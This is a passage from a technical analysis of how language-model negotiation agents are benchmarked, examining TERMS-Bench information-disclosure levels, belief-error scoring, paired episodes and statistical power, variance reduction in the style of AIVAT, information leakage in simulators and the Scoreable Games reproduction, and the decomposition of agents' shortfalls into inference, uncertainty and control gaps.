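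| L3 | Its reservation price | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.182 | 0.176 |

The 95% confidence intervals range from ±0.01 to ±0.03. Messages slightly raised one model's figures and slightly lowered the other's. The rest of this section uses the results without messages.

GPT-5's share rose by 0.409 between L0 and L3. The disclosures before the reservation price raised it from 0.558 to 0.636, which is 19% of the total increase, and the reservation price accounted for the other 81%. With messages on, the earlier disclosures accounted for 21%.

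Two thirds of the 0.078 gain came from the formulas, which contain nothing about the particular counterpart. One possible reason is that they let the agent see that a tough early offer carries little risk, because the counterpart never walks out before round 5. Telling the agent the family as well made no measurable difference. Adding urgency and stance contributed 0.028, but the confidence intervals with and without them overlap. Both levels used the same episodes, so comparing matched pairs might settle whether that gain is real.

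The simulator's formulas explain why the reservation price matters so much more than urgency. Raising a seller's urgency from 0 to 1 affects its acceptance score as much as raising the offer by about 17 points on the 100-point scale. That is a large effect, but a buyer that knows the reservation price hardly needs to know the urgency, because the seller will almost always accept eventually if the buyer keeps offering that price. A buyer that knows the urgency but not the reservation price can spend all ten rounds making offers that the seller will never accept.

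But an agent can earn most of this surplus without being told the reservation price. The reference policy knows the formulas, the family and the hidden tone labels, but has to infer the reservation price from the counterpart's moves. On the standard test, GLM-5.1's share of 0.686 was 76.8% of the reference policy's surplus, so the reference policy's own share was roughly 0.9. The best possible player at L2 should do about as well, while GPT-5's share was 0.636. A better player could therefore have won most of the difference between L2 and L3 without being told the reservation price.

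Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that the remaining 80% requires strategic action under uncertainty. But an agent could play better by estimating the limit more accurately or by making better offers from the same estimate.

### Were the agent's beliefs good enough?

Zhang and colleagues argue that inaccurate beliefs are not what limits the agents' performance. In each round, they asked the agent to estimate the counterpart's type, then scored the estimate. Between L0 and L2, the average belief error fell from 0.240 to 0.037 for GPT-5 and from 0.249 to 0.128 for GPT-4o-mini. Yet they describe the difference in surplus share between the two models as essentially unchanged, at about half a unit. They conclude that the weaker model's problem must be turning beliefs into action, since much better beliefs did not close the gap.

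Their own results do not quite match this description, since the gap grew from 0.36 at L0 to 0.49 at L2. The larger difficulty is how they calculate belief error. It is the average of three components:

- **Reservation price:** the distance between the estimate and the true value, as a fraction of the price range.
- **Urgency:** the distance between the estimate and the true value, on the scale from 0 to 1.
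- **Stance:** a Brier score, which is 0 if the agent puts all its probability on the true stance and 1 if it puts it all on a wrong one. Equal odds on the three stances score 0.33.

At L2, the evaluator tells the agent two of the three answers. An agent that copies them into its report will have a much lower average error, even if it knows nothing about the reservation price.

GPT-5's average error of 0.037 means that its three errors add up to 0.111. If its urgency and stance errors were zero, its reservation price error would be about 11 points on the 100-point price scale, which is between a third and two thirds of the width of a typical bargaining range. A buyer that is wrong by that much can easily give away a large part of the surplus or keep making offers below the seller's limit.

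GPT-5's reservation-price error at L2 may have been smaller. Its average error was still 0.026 at L3, where the evaluator had told it all three answers, so it did not copy everything it was given. If that remaining error was all in urgency and stance, and was the same at L2, the reservation-price error at L2 was about 3 points. The published averages are consistent with an error anywhere from about 3 to 11 points.

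Even a perfect reasoner would make some error, especially in early rounds when it has seen few moves. An evaluator would need GPT-5's reservation-price error as a separate figure to judge its beliefs, and would need to compare it with the error of the exact posterior in the same rounds.

GPT-4o-mini's L2 figures suggest that its beliefs were poor. Its three errors add up to 0.384. At L3 it reported all three facts almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.006, so it probably copied the urgency and stance correctly at L2 too. That would leave an error of about 37 or 38 points on the reservation price. If reservation prices were spread evenly between 0 and 100, an agent that always guessed 50 would be wrong by only 25 on average. GPT-4o-mini's low surplus at L2 is therefore weak evidence that it acts badly on good beliefs, because its most important belief was probably very inaccurate.

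### Revealing the price as a ceiling check

At L3, the agent hardly needs to reason about its counterpart. A buyer with a limit of 70 that knows the seller's limit is 40 can offer 41 and keep repeating it. If the seller accepts, the buyer gets 29 of the 30 points available, a share of 0.967. GPT-5's average share at this level is also 0.967. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat L3 as a "leakage upper-bound anchor" rather than another step in the test. Leakage here means the agent has received the answer it was supposed to work out.

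L3 is still a useful check on the test itself. If GPT-5 had stayed near 0.6 even with the reservation price in its instructions, the cause might have been a confusing prompt, a scoring fault or a counterpart that rarely accepts reasonable offers. Its score of 0.967 makes these problems unlikely. The score also shows that GPT-5 can act on a reservation price it knows for certain, but not that it would make good offers from an uncertain estimate.

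GPT-4o-mini's result at L3 is the strongest evidence of poor action in the test. Its estimate of the reservation price was off by less than 2 points on average (an average belief error of 0.006), but its surplus share was 0.182, no better than the 0.201 it achieved when it knew nothing.

Dividing these shares by the average share in closed deals gives the deal rates. GPT-4o-mini closed about 59% of feasible deals at L3, up from 54% at L0, so it still missed about two in five when it knew exactly what the counterpart would accept. Its average share of the bargaining range in closed deals fell from 0.371 at L0 to 0.310 at L3.

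An episode from the standard test shows how an agent can waste this kind of information. GPT-4o-mini was selling with a minimum price of 30.9 to a buyer who would pay up to 51.6. It opened at 90, received one counter-offer and ended the negotiation without trying a second price, explaining that it could not accept a price below its minimum. To profit from knowing the buyer's limit, it would have had to lower its price by almost 40 points.

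## Ruling out luck and leakage

An agent's score may change between two information conditions for reasons other than the information supplied. The agent may have been luckier in one condition, or private facts may have reached it by a route the evaluator did not intend.

### Replaying the same episodes

Replaying the same episodes in every condition removes much of the luck. Zhang and colleagues use separate seeds to fix the counterpart's stance, both sides' urgency, the harshness of the opening offer and the width of the bargaining range. An episode with a narrow range is therefore equally narrow for every agent in every condition.

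The main test combines three regimes, six families, two roles and two choices of who opens, with 25 episodes per combination, or 1,800 per agent. The groups are equal in size because roles and openers can have large effects, as they did in the bargaining game of Erdogan and colleagues. If the agent opened most episodes, the average could hide a disclosure that helps only when the other side opens. With equal groups, the evaluator can check each one.

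For each episode, the evaluator then subtracts the agent's score in one condition from its score in the other, and averages these differences across episodes. Suppose an agent's surplus share rises from 0.80 to 0.86 in an easy episode and from 0.30 to 0.34 in a hard one. Subtracting removes the large gap in scores between the two episodes and leaves differences of 0.06 and 0.04.

### How many episodes a test needs

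Surplus shares vary a lot from one episode to the next. Claude Opus 4.6's average share has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.014 over 1,200 feasible episodes, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a disclosure really raises an agent's average by 5 points. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this, known as 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. If each condition uses its own random episodes, the number needed in each is

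*n* = 2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 5² = 392

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If both conditions use the same episodes, the formula is multiplied by (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the agent's scores in the two conditions.

| Correlation between conditions | Standard deviation of the difference | Episodes needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
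| 0 (same as unpaired) | 35.4 | 392 |
| 0.3 | 29.6 | 275 |
| 0.5 | 25.0 | 196 |
| 0.8 | 15.8 | 79 |

Detecting smaller effects takes many more episodes. With a standard deviation of 25, an unpaired test would need about 1,250 episodes per level to detect a true gain of 2.8 points, the amount GPT-5 gained from learning the counterpart's urgency and stance. A paired test could detect the same gain with the roughly 480 episodes per level that Zhang and colleagues had, if the correlation between paired scores was at least 0.62.

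The formula assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, which is less reliable in small samples because every failed negotiation scores exactly zero. A bootstrap interval does not need this assumption. If a test has 600 paired differences, the evaluator draws 600 of them at random, allowing repeats, and records their average. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If the interval excludes zero, a lucky selection of episodes is an unlikely explanation for the result.

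However, the evaluator has to resample whole sets of hidden facts rather than single episodes. Zhang and colleagues reuse each set in all three regimes, so their 1,800 episodes come from only 600 sets. The 1,200 feasible episodes form 600 pairs, with the same prices in both episodes of a pair, so an interval that treats them as independent is probably too narrow.

### What a single run leaves unmeasured

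Zhang and colleagues ran each episode once per model at temperature zero, a setting that makes a language model always choose the most probable next word. Hosted models can still give different answers to the same prompt, because small rounding differences in the provider's computation can change which word is most probable. The simulator also decides at random whether to accept an offer.

With many episodes, this randomness mostly averages out, and the confidence interval accounts for the rest. But a single run cannot show whether an agent would fail the same episode again, so a striking transcript may be a fluke. It also cannot reveal anything that shifts all the episodes together, such as an update to the model between two conditions. Alternating between the conditions, instead of finishing one before starting the other, protects against that.

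Repeating part of the test would show how much pairing can help. Suppose the overall standard deviation is 25, but repeated runs of the same episode in the same condition vary with a standard deviation of 15. The correlation between two such runs is 1 − 15²/25² = 0.64. Runs in different conditions will usually correlate less, so an evaluator looking for a 5-point effect should plan for at least 141 episodes. The repeated runs also check for false alarms, since comparing a condition with itself should give a difference close to zero.

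### When the random numbers stop matching

Matching seeds give two conditions the same starting point, but the negotiations can diverge as soon as the agent acts differently. In the earlier example, the neutral seller with a limit of 40 has a 56% chance of accepting 48 in round 4. The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the seller accepts if it is below 0.56. If the number is 0.58, the seller refuses and the negotiation continues. If extra information had led the buyer to offer 52 instead, the chance of acceptance would have been 62%, and the same number would have closed the deal, leaving no later rounds to match with those in the other condition.

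The match between conditions can break even sooner if the simulator takes all its random numbers from one list, because an extra draw in one condition shifts every later number. For instance, if an offer below the seller's limit triggers an extra draw to check for a walk-away, the acceptance decision in round 6 can end up using a number that the other condition used for price noise. Reserving a number for each purpose in each round prevents this, but the numbers only help while the two negotiations remain similar.

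### Adjusting scores for luck

Poker researchers have a method for removing some of the remaining luck. They needed it because even long matches can be inconclusive. In 2015, the poker program Claudico lost an 80,000-hand match against four professionals by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, adjust each score for random events whose probabilities the evaluator knows. For every such event, they add a correction:

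correction = average estimated value before the event − estimated value after what actually happened

The correction therefore lowers the score after a lucky event and raises it after an unlucky one. Suppose a buyer offers 48 in the last round, with a 73% chance of gaining 22 and a 27% chance of gaining nothing. The offer is worth about 16 on average. If the seller accepts, the correction is 16 − 22 = −6, so the adjusted score is 22 − 6 = 16. If the seller refuses, the correction is 16 − 0 = 16, so the adjusted score is 0 + 16 = 16. In both cases, the adjusted score reflects the quality of the buyer's offer rather than the result of the random draw.

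The corrections average zero even if the estimated values are wrong, because the evaluator subtracts the values from their own average. Bad estimates therefore remove less of the luck but don't bias the average score. Burch and colleagues tested this in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, using a rough set of values. Adjusting for the cards alone lowered the standard deviation by 18%. AIVAT, which also adjusted for the random choices of the player whose strategy the researchers knew, lowered it by about 68%, enough to reach the same conclusion with a tenth of the hands.

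This method suits simulated negotiation well because the evaluator knows the probability of every acceptance, walk-away and counter-offer, and the reference policy's calculations already include a value for each position. Pairing would account for luck in the starting facts, and the corrections for luck during play. Zhang and colleagues use only matched seeds, so it is unknown how much the corrections would help in negotiation.

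AIVAT also averages over the cards that the known player could have held, because the opponent did not see them and would have acted the same way. In the standard negotiation test, an evaluator could similarly average over all the types that might have made the counterpart's moves. But an agent that knows the counterpart's type would have treated another type differently, so the evaluator can then average only over facts still hidden from the agent.

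The evaluator must also fix the estimated values before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) chose the values after the match, using 10,000 hands played between the program Pluribus and human professionals. When they chose values that made the scores vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win at more than 20 times the rate that poker players regard as immense, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. With other values, they could make the same player look like a clear winner or a clear loser. Evaluators can avoid this problem by computing the values from the simulator's formulas before any agent plays.

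### Prices that give away the limit

The counterpart's first price can reveal its limit. If harshness were fixed at 0.5, an agent that knew the formulas and the seller's urgency and stance could use the opening price of 65.5 in the earlier example to estimate the seller's limit at 40, give or take about 3.5. TERMS-Bench prevents this by making harshness random.

An evaluator can test whether a defence against leakage works by simulating several thousand opening prices and fitting a simple formula that predicts the opponent's limit from the opening price and the agent's own limit. If the prediction is nearly exact, the opening price still reveals too much.

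Later offers can also reveal the limit, because the simulator never lets a seller go below it. When random noise would push the price lower, the program sets it to exactly the limit. The seller then repeats that price for the rest of the negotiation.

More noise makes this more likely. Suppose a neutral seller with a limit of 40 and an urgency of 0.5 has just asked for 50, and the buyer has not been conceding. In the Candid family, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the seller has almost no chance of reaching 40 with its next offer. In the Stochastic family, where the standard deviation is 8, the chance is 18%. The simulator also blocks price increases, so upward noise has little effect while downward noise lowers the price. The average concession in this example is 3.9 in the Stochastic family and 2.6 in the Candid family. Zhang and colleagues report that agents did relatively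 well against Stochastic counterparts despite the noisy prices and tone, and these faster concessions may be part of the reason.

Excluding the episodes in which a seller reached its limit would penalize patient buyers, who push sellers to their limits more often and would lose some of their best results. A better check is to run a simple program that waits until the price stops moving and then accepts. If the program does as well as the language models, a high score does not require reasoning about the counterpart.

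### Messages written with too much knowledge

The counterpart's messages can also reveal private facts. When the counterpart is a language model, its instructions usually include its limit, and it may state that limit outright. TERMS-Bench prevents direct disclosure of the limit, urgency or stance by never giving them to the model that writes the messages.

In the Candid and Expressive families, the tone labels still carry some information about the seller's limit. The simulator makes a conceding tone more likely when the seller has just given up a larger fraction of the distance to its limit. Suppose a neutral seller lowers its price from 60 to 58 in round 4. If its limit is 40, it has given up a tenth of the distance, and the chance of a conceding label is 30%. If its limit is 55, it has given up two fifths, and the chance is 46%. The posterior takes this into account, so the labels are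 legitimate evidence within the test. But switching off the messages removes a small clue about the limit as well as clues about stance.

To find unintended clues, an evaluator can remove the prices from the messages and ask a separate model to guess the limit. If the model guesses more accurately than a calculation based on the labels, the wording contains clues to the limit.

The most extreme form of this leakage comes from letting one model write both sides of the conversation. This was common in early social simulations. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared three arrangements:

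- **Script:** one model knew both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation.
- **Agents:** two models each played one character and knew only that character's private information.
- **Mindreaders:** two models each played one character but could also see the other's private information.

The study ran 450 simulations of each arrangement with GPT-3.5 and 450 with Mixtral-8x7B, both now old models. GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals. Scripts and mindreaders did significantly better than ordinary agents overall, so a test that used either arrangement would have overestimated what the models could do without the shared information.

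Mindreaders did about as well as scripts when two characters had to find a friend in common, but significantly worse when the characters haggled over an item for sale. Scripted buyers and sellers always reached a deal, while separate agents tended to leave when agreement looked unlikely. Knowing the other side's secrets therefore accounts for only part of the scripts' success in bargaining. A script's single author also decides when each side gives in, which no real negotiator can do.

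Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations, but this only slightly improved its performance when it had to play one character without seeing the other's information. To keep private information from leaking between the two sides, an evaluator can use separate model calls for each side, save every prompt, and search each one for the other side's private values.

### What the agent may know before it starts

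Zhang and colleagues have published the simulator's formulas and nearly all of its parameters. Later models may therefore be trained on this information, which would give them the L1 disclosure without the evaluator's knowledge. That disclosure raised GPT-5's share by about 0.05, so a newer model could gain a similar amount on the standard test without being better at negotiating. An agent with web access could also look up the formulas during the test.

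A simple first check is to ask the model about the rules, such as the round in which the counterpart can first walk away. But a model may use knowledge that it fails to recall when asked. A stronger check is to change the parameters, for instance by allowing walk-aways from round 3. If a model does well under the published rules and much worse under new rules of similar difficulty, it has probably learned the published ones. The evaluator should also run older models on both versions to check that they are similarly difficult.

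Tests that use real products can also leak information. In one version of their test, Zhang and colleagues use 831 Amazon products and base the price limits on each product's price history. A model that remembers those prices has a clue to the limits that other models lack. Zhang and colleagues show every agent the product's market range, which reduces this advantage.

Replaying episodes can leak information between conditions. An agent that keeps notes between negotiations might first meet an episode in the condition that reveals the limit, then recognise it in the standard condition, so the evaluator has to clear the agent's memory after every episode. Fresh, unpublished seeds prevent developers from training a model on the exact episodes in the test.

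### When the test program publishes private notes

Faulty software can also leak information, and the leak may look like a mistake by the agent. This happened in Scoreable Games (Abdelnabi et al., 2024), a benchmark in which six language-model agents negotiate over a construction project with five issues, such as the height of a tower. Each agent has a private score for every option and needs a minimum total. After 24 rounds, the leading party proposes a final deal. The deal succeeds if at least five of the six parties, including the two with a veto, reach their minimum. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 possible deals would succeed.

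Each agent writes private notes before its public answer and must mark where the answer begins. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-4 to read the conversations and judge whether an agent had revealed its scores. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark and found that most of the leakage in its runs came from the program, which showed a model's private notes to everyone when the model left out the marker.

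They changed the program to accept answers with small formatting errors and to end the game if it could not find a public answer. They then repeated 20 games with each of the six models that had leaked the most:

| Model | Messages that leaked, before and after | Games with a successful deal, before and after | Games that ended early after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 69.4% → 0% | 25% → 35% | 0% |
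| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.6% → 0% | 65% → 44% | 10% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.8% → 0.4% | 10% → 35% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 24.8% → 0% | 30% → 27% | 25% |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.2% → 0.3% | 30% → 8% | 40% |
| Ministral-8B | 7.1% → 0% | 25% → 22% | 10% |

Success rates fell for four models and rose for two, and because each rate is based on 20 games or fewer, none of the six changes is clearly larger than chance. The changes are therefore weak evidence for Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' claim that success rates fell because the agents had lost access to each other's private information. The new rates also exclude games that ended early. Counting those as failures would lower Llama-2-13B's rate from 8% to 5%.

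The new leakage figures are also limited, because the revised check searches for words that mark private notes, such as "scratchpad", and would miss an agent that stated its scores in an ordinary sentence. The near-zero figures show that the program has stopped publishing the notes, but the agents may still be revealing secrets. To test a leak detector, an evaluator can plant disclosures in some transcripts, using both exact numbers and paraphrases, and count how many the detector finds.

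The reproduction also revealed two scoring faults that could inflate results. If the leading party failed to make a valid final proposal, the program scored its last valid one instead. The program also lowered that party's minimum score by 10 points in every game, although the agents' instructions described the 10 points as a bonus for unanimous agreement.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues then tested how much the results depended on the prompt. The benchmark's prompts can ask an agent to review earlier deals, consider what others want, draft three candidate deals and plan its next move. Abdelnabi and colleagues had tried only some combinations of these steps. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 with two models and played 20 games for each. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% and was highest with none of the four steps. Qwen2.5-72B's ranged from 80% to 95%.

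They warn that different prompts could favour different models, but Qwen had the higher success rate with all 16 prompts. Qwen's scores varied no more than expected by chance in samples of 20 games. GPT-4o mini's scores varied more, largely because of a single result of 5%. The measure of success mattered more than the prompt. When only unanimous deals counted, GPT-4o mini did at least as well as Qwen with every prompt.

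Changing the game reversed the order of two models. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of the basic games and GPT-4o mini in 55%. In another game with different scores and a different story, Mistral-Small never succeeded, while GPT-4o mini again reached 55%. Comparing the models on only one of the games would have been misleading, no matter how many times the evaluator repeated it.

When an agent's reply is too badly formatted for the program to read, TERMS-Bench accepts the counterpart's current offer for the agent if that offer is at least as good as no deal. Otherwise it offers the agent's own reservation price, which would leave the agent with no gain. Invalid replies were rare in the main test, but a longer prompt full of formulas could make them more common. The agent's score would then fall in the condition with more information, even if it had understood everything. Zhang and colleagues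 log each substitution, so an evaluator can compare how often they occur in each condition.

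## Splitting the shortfall into inference, uncertainty and control

An agent that has had average luck and no leaked information can still fall short of the best possible play, and its developer needs to know why. Better inference will help if the agent misjudges its counterpart, but not if it judges the counterpart correctly and then makes poor offers. Zhang and colleagues try to measure these causes separately by replaying episodes under different information conditions and subtracting the results.

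### Four conditions and three gaps

The comparison uses four conditions:

- **Base:** The agent sees the counterpart's prices and messages and has to work out everything else.
- **Posterior:** The agent also receives a summary of the correct posterior, updated in every round.
- **True type:** The evaluator tells the agent the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance.
- **Reference:** The reference policy plays instead of the agent.

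In each condition, the evaluator records the average gain in price points, counting no deal as zero. Average gain gives wide bargaining ranges more weight than surplus share does, but it is the right measure here because the reference policy maximises it.

Call the four averages *B*, *P*, *T* and *R*. The agent's total shortfall is *R* − *B*, which splits into three gaps:

*R* − *B* = (*P* − *B*) + (*T* − *P*) + (*R* − *T*)

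- *P* − *B* is the inference gap, the gain from replacing the agent's own beliefs with correct ones.
- *T* − *P* is the uncertainty gap, the further gain from removing the doubt that remains even in correct beliefs.
- *R* − *T* is the control gap, the distance to the reference policy that remains when the agent knows the counterpart's type.

The gaps add up to the total whatever the values of *P* and *T*, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is therefore no evidence that the gaps measure what their names suggest.

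### The published shares

Zhang and colleagues report each gap as a percentage of the total shortfall. In the table, the control shares for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, and the uncertainty share for GPT-4o-mini, come from subtracting each model's published shares from 100%.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
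| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that different agents fail for different reasons. They call GPT-4o-mini control-limited because it gained almost nothing from learning the truth. They call Opus 4.7 and Grok uncertainty-limited, and describe Opus 4.6 as a mixture.

Newer models have replaced all four, so these shares are now more useful for judging the method than for choosing an agent. In May 2026, the TERMS-Bench leaderboard had columns for surplus, deal rate, belief error and rule violations, but none for the three gaps. Developers may have to run the extra conditions themselves to measure the gaps for a current model.

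### From percentages to points

Each percentage is a share of that model's own shortfall, so the same percentage can represent very different numbers of points. In the standard test, the reference policy gained an average of 15.0 points across all episodes, including the third in which no deal was possible. Opus 4.6 gained about 11.6, Opus 4.7 gained 11.1, Grok gained 10.0 and GPT-4o-mini gained 3.4. The shortfall was therefore 11.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 3.9 for Opus 4.7. GPT-4o-mini's 8% for uncertainty and Grok's 18% for inference both come to about 0.9 points.

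Opus 4.7 has an inference gap of only 0.04 points. This is probably indistinguishable from zero, because the 95% confidence interval for the model's total shortfall is ±0.36.

Percentages are also hard to average. Zhang and colleagues normalise the gaps within each counterpart family. Suppose an agent falls 1 point short against one family, with a control gap of −1, and 9 points short against another, with a control gap of +1. The control shares are −100% and 11%, which average about −44% even though the control gaps cancel out. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging the gains before dividing.

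### A reference that knows less than the agent

A control gap of −31% means that Opus 4.7 did better than the reference policy once it knew the counterpart's type. This can happen because Zhang and colleagues define the reference policy as acting on the posterior, while the agent in the true-type condition knows the actual type. They describe the four conditions as nested, each adding to the last, but the reference policy has less information about the counterpart than the agent in the condition before it.

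In the earlier example of a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the buyer values the item at 70, and the seller's limit is equally likely to be 20 or 40. Suppose the seller first sends a message whose tone points to the correct limit 80% of the time. As before, a buyer who plays optimally earns 35 on average with this evidence and 40 with the true limit, so a reference policy that acts on the posterior earns 35.

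A tone-deaf buyer does not understand the message, so it offers 40 every time and earns 30. When given the correct probabilities, it plays perfectly and earns 35. When told the limit, it again plays perfectly and earns 40.

The overpaying buyer always offers 5 more than the best play would. It also misses the meaning of the tone, so in the base condition it offers 45 and earns 25. With the posterior, it offers 25 when the limit is probably 20 and 45 when the limit is probably 40, and earns 30.5 on average. When told the limit, it offers 25 if the limit is 20 and 45 if it is 40, and earns 35 on average.

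| | Tone-deaf buyer | Overpaying buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 25 |
| Posterior | 35 | 30.5 |
| True limit | 40 | 35 |
| Inference gap | 5 | 5.5 |
| Uncertainty gap | 5 | 4.5 |
| Control gap, reference earns 35 | −5 | 0 |
| Control gap, reference earns 40 | 0 | 5 |

The tone-deaf buyer has a control gap of −5 against the reference that earns 35, although it makes no mistakes once it knows the seller's limit. The overpaying buyer has no control gap against the same reference, although it gives away 5 points in every deal even when it knows the limit. The last row uses a reference that also knows the limit, and it shows the correct gaps of 0 for the tone-deaf buyer and 5 for the overpaying buyer.

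The size of the error follows from the formula. Let *F* be the average gain of a reference policy that knows the true type. Then

*R* − *T* = (*F* − *T*) − (*F* − *R*)

The published control gap equals the real gap (*F* − *T*) minus the amount a perfect player would gain from learning the type (*F* − *R*). Free information cannot hurt a perfect player, so this gain is never negative. The published gap is therefore too small unless the gain is zero.

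The problem gets worse as agents improve. Suppose a buyer earns 34 in the base condition, 35 with the posterior and 40 with the truth. Its total shortfall against the reference is only 1 point, so its shares are 100% for inference, 500% for uncertainty and −500% for control. A strong agent will tend to have a large uncertainty share and a negative control share simply because its total shortfall is small. If a buyer plays perfectly in every condition, the total is zero and the shares are undefined.

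GPT-5 shows a similar pattern in the disclosure experiment, where its share of the surplus rose from 0.558 to 0.967 when it was given the reservation price. The reference policy's share was roughly 0.9 on the standard test. If the two tests are comparable, the control gap is about −20% of the total shortfall.

The mismatch also changes what "uncertainty-limited" means. In the posterior condition, the agent and the reference policy have nearly the same information about the counterpart's type, yet 99% of Opus 4.7's shortfall remained. The reference faced the same uncertainty and did better, so uncertainty alone cannot explain the shortfall. Opus 4.7 may have made poor offers under uncertainty, or it may have lacked something else that the reference had, such as the simulator's formulas. Zhang and colleagues come close to this when they write that stronger agents are limited by their decisions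 under unresolved uncertainty.

### Could the grid explain the negative gap?

Zhang and colleagues explain negative values differently. They write that a negative inference gap means the posterior lowered the agent's gain, perhaps because the extra text disrupted its bargaining. A negative control gap means that the informed model "exceeded the discretized oracle reference on those episodes". On their account, this happens because the grid of prices and types makes the computed policy slightly worse than the true optimum.

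The grid does lower the reference's payoff. With about 50 price levels, allowed offers are about 2 points apart, so a reference buyer that knows the seller's limit has to round it up to the next level and loses about 1 point per deal on average. A language model can offer the exact limit. But the mismatch in information produces a negative gap even without a grid. The one-offer example has no grid, and the tone-deaf buyer's control gap there is still −5.

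The appendices are inconsistent about what information the reference policy has. In the sections that derive the policy and describe the four conditions, it acts on the posterior, but a results table and an experiment on prompts call it a "full-information" oracle. If the policy were given the type, the comparison would be fair, and only the grid or luck could make the control gap negative.

The reference policy's surplus share of roughly 0.9 is more typical of a policy that has to infer the counterpart's limit than of one that knows it. A fully informed policy should take nearly all of the surplus by repeating an offer at the limit, and rounding prices would lower its share by only about 4%. However, the coarse grid of types could also have lowered the reference policy's share.

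A direct test would be to repeat the calculation with a finer grid. The negative gap should shrink towards zero if the grid causes it, but most of the gap will remain if the mismatch is the cause. Zhang and colleagues link to a code repository, where someone rerunning the test should also be able to check which facts the policy receives.

### Adding a second reference policy

The fix is to compute two reference policies, one that acts on the posterior and one that is given the true type. The second is much easier to compute because it requires no belief updates, only the backward calculation used earlier for a neutral seller with a known limit of 40.

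With both references, the evaluator can replace the original split with one in which every comparison is fair:

*F* − *B* = (*P* − *B*) + (*R* − *P*) + (*F* − *R*)

The first part is still the inference gap. The second, *R* − *P*, compares the agent with a perfect player that has the same posterior, so it measures how well the agent acts on uncertain facts. The third, *F* − *R*, is what a perfect player loses because of uncertainty, so no improvement in the agent could remove it. A separate comparison, *F* − *T*, measures how well the agent acts on known facts.

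The tone-deaf buyer's only fault is that it cannot read the tone. The three parts of its shortfall are 5, 0 and 5, and the separate comparison is 0. The overpaying buyer also misreads the tone, and it makes poor offers whether or not the facts are certain. The three parts of its shortfall are 5.5, 4.5 and 5, and the separate comparison is 5.

The published figures are enough for a rough version of this calculation for the four models. Applying each model's shares to its total shortfall gives estimates of *P* and *T*. Given the true type, Opus 4.7 would have averaged about 16.2 points. A perfect player with the same facts would do at least as well, but no player could average more than about 16.5, because only two thirds of the episodes had a bargaining range and the ranges were about 25 wide. *F* must therefore be close to 16.2, the value used in the last column.

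| Model | Base | With the posterior | With the true type | Lost on uncertain facts | Lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 16.2 | 3.9 | about 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 14.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 12.3 | 12.6 |

These estimates assume that the shares apply to the average shortfall over the whole standard test and that the reference policy acts on the posterior. If both are true, some of the diagnoses change. Grok's control gap is no longer zero, because it loses at least 1.2 points when it knows everything about the counterpart. That is about 20% of its distance from fully informed perfect play. Opus 4.6's control share rises from 29% to about 48%, so control replaces uncertainty as its largest problem.

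GPT-4o-mini's control share is 98% with either reference, so its diagnosis doesn't change. It gains so little from knowing the truth that a slightly higher reference makes no difference. Opus 4.7 takes nearly everything when it knows the facts but loses about 3.9 points when it has to act on probabilities.

### Information first or skill first

Even with the right references, the size of each part can depend on the order of the steps. The original split improves the agent's information first and its play last, but an evaluator could just as well improve the play first.

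The split of Grok's shortfall between information and skill depends on which one the evaluator corrects first. Grok earns an estimated 10.9 points with the posterior, 5.3 fewer than the 16.2 points of a perfect player that knows the type. If the evaluator reveals the type first, Grok rises to 15.0, so information accounts for 4.1 points, or 77% of the shortfall, and skill for the remaining 1.2. If the evaluator first replaces Grok with a perfect player, the average also rises to 15.0, which is what the reference policy earns from the posterior. In that order, skill accounts for 4.1 points and information for 1.2.

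This happens because information and skill can substitute for each other. Grok gains 4.1 points from learning the type, but a perfect player gains only 1.2 because it can already do well without knowing the type. GPT-4o-mini gains 0.9 points, close to the perfect player's 1.2, so the order hardly matters and skill accounts for more than 90% of the difference either way.

A standard way to deal with this is Shapley averaging, based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors. For Grok, information and skill would each receive (4.1 + 1.2)/2 = 2.65 points. With two reference policies, the evaluator already has all the numbers for this calculation.

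The average no longer depends on the order, but it does not predict the effect of any change someone could make to the agent. A company deciding whether to pay for better market data should use the information-first result, which measures what the data would be worth to its current agent. A developer deciding whether to train the agent to act better on uncertain facts should use the skill-first result. For these decisions, the two results are more useful than their average, and a large difference between them is worth reporting.

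Swapping the first two steps of the original split is harder, because the evaluator would need to know how well a perfect player would do if it held the agent's beliefs. The agent states an estimate of the counterpart's type in each round, so the evaluator could convert that estimate into probabilities and let the computed policy act on them. If the agent gives only a single price, the evaluator would have to assume how sure the agent is.

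### Why an inference gap can be small

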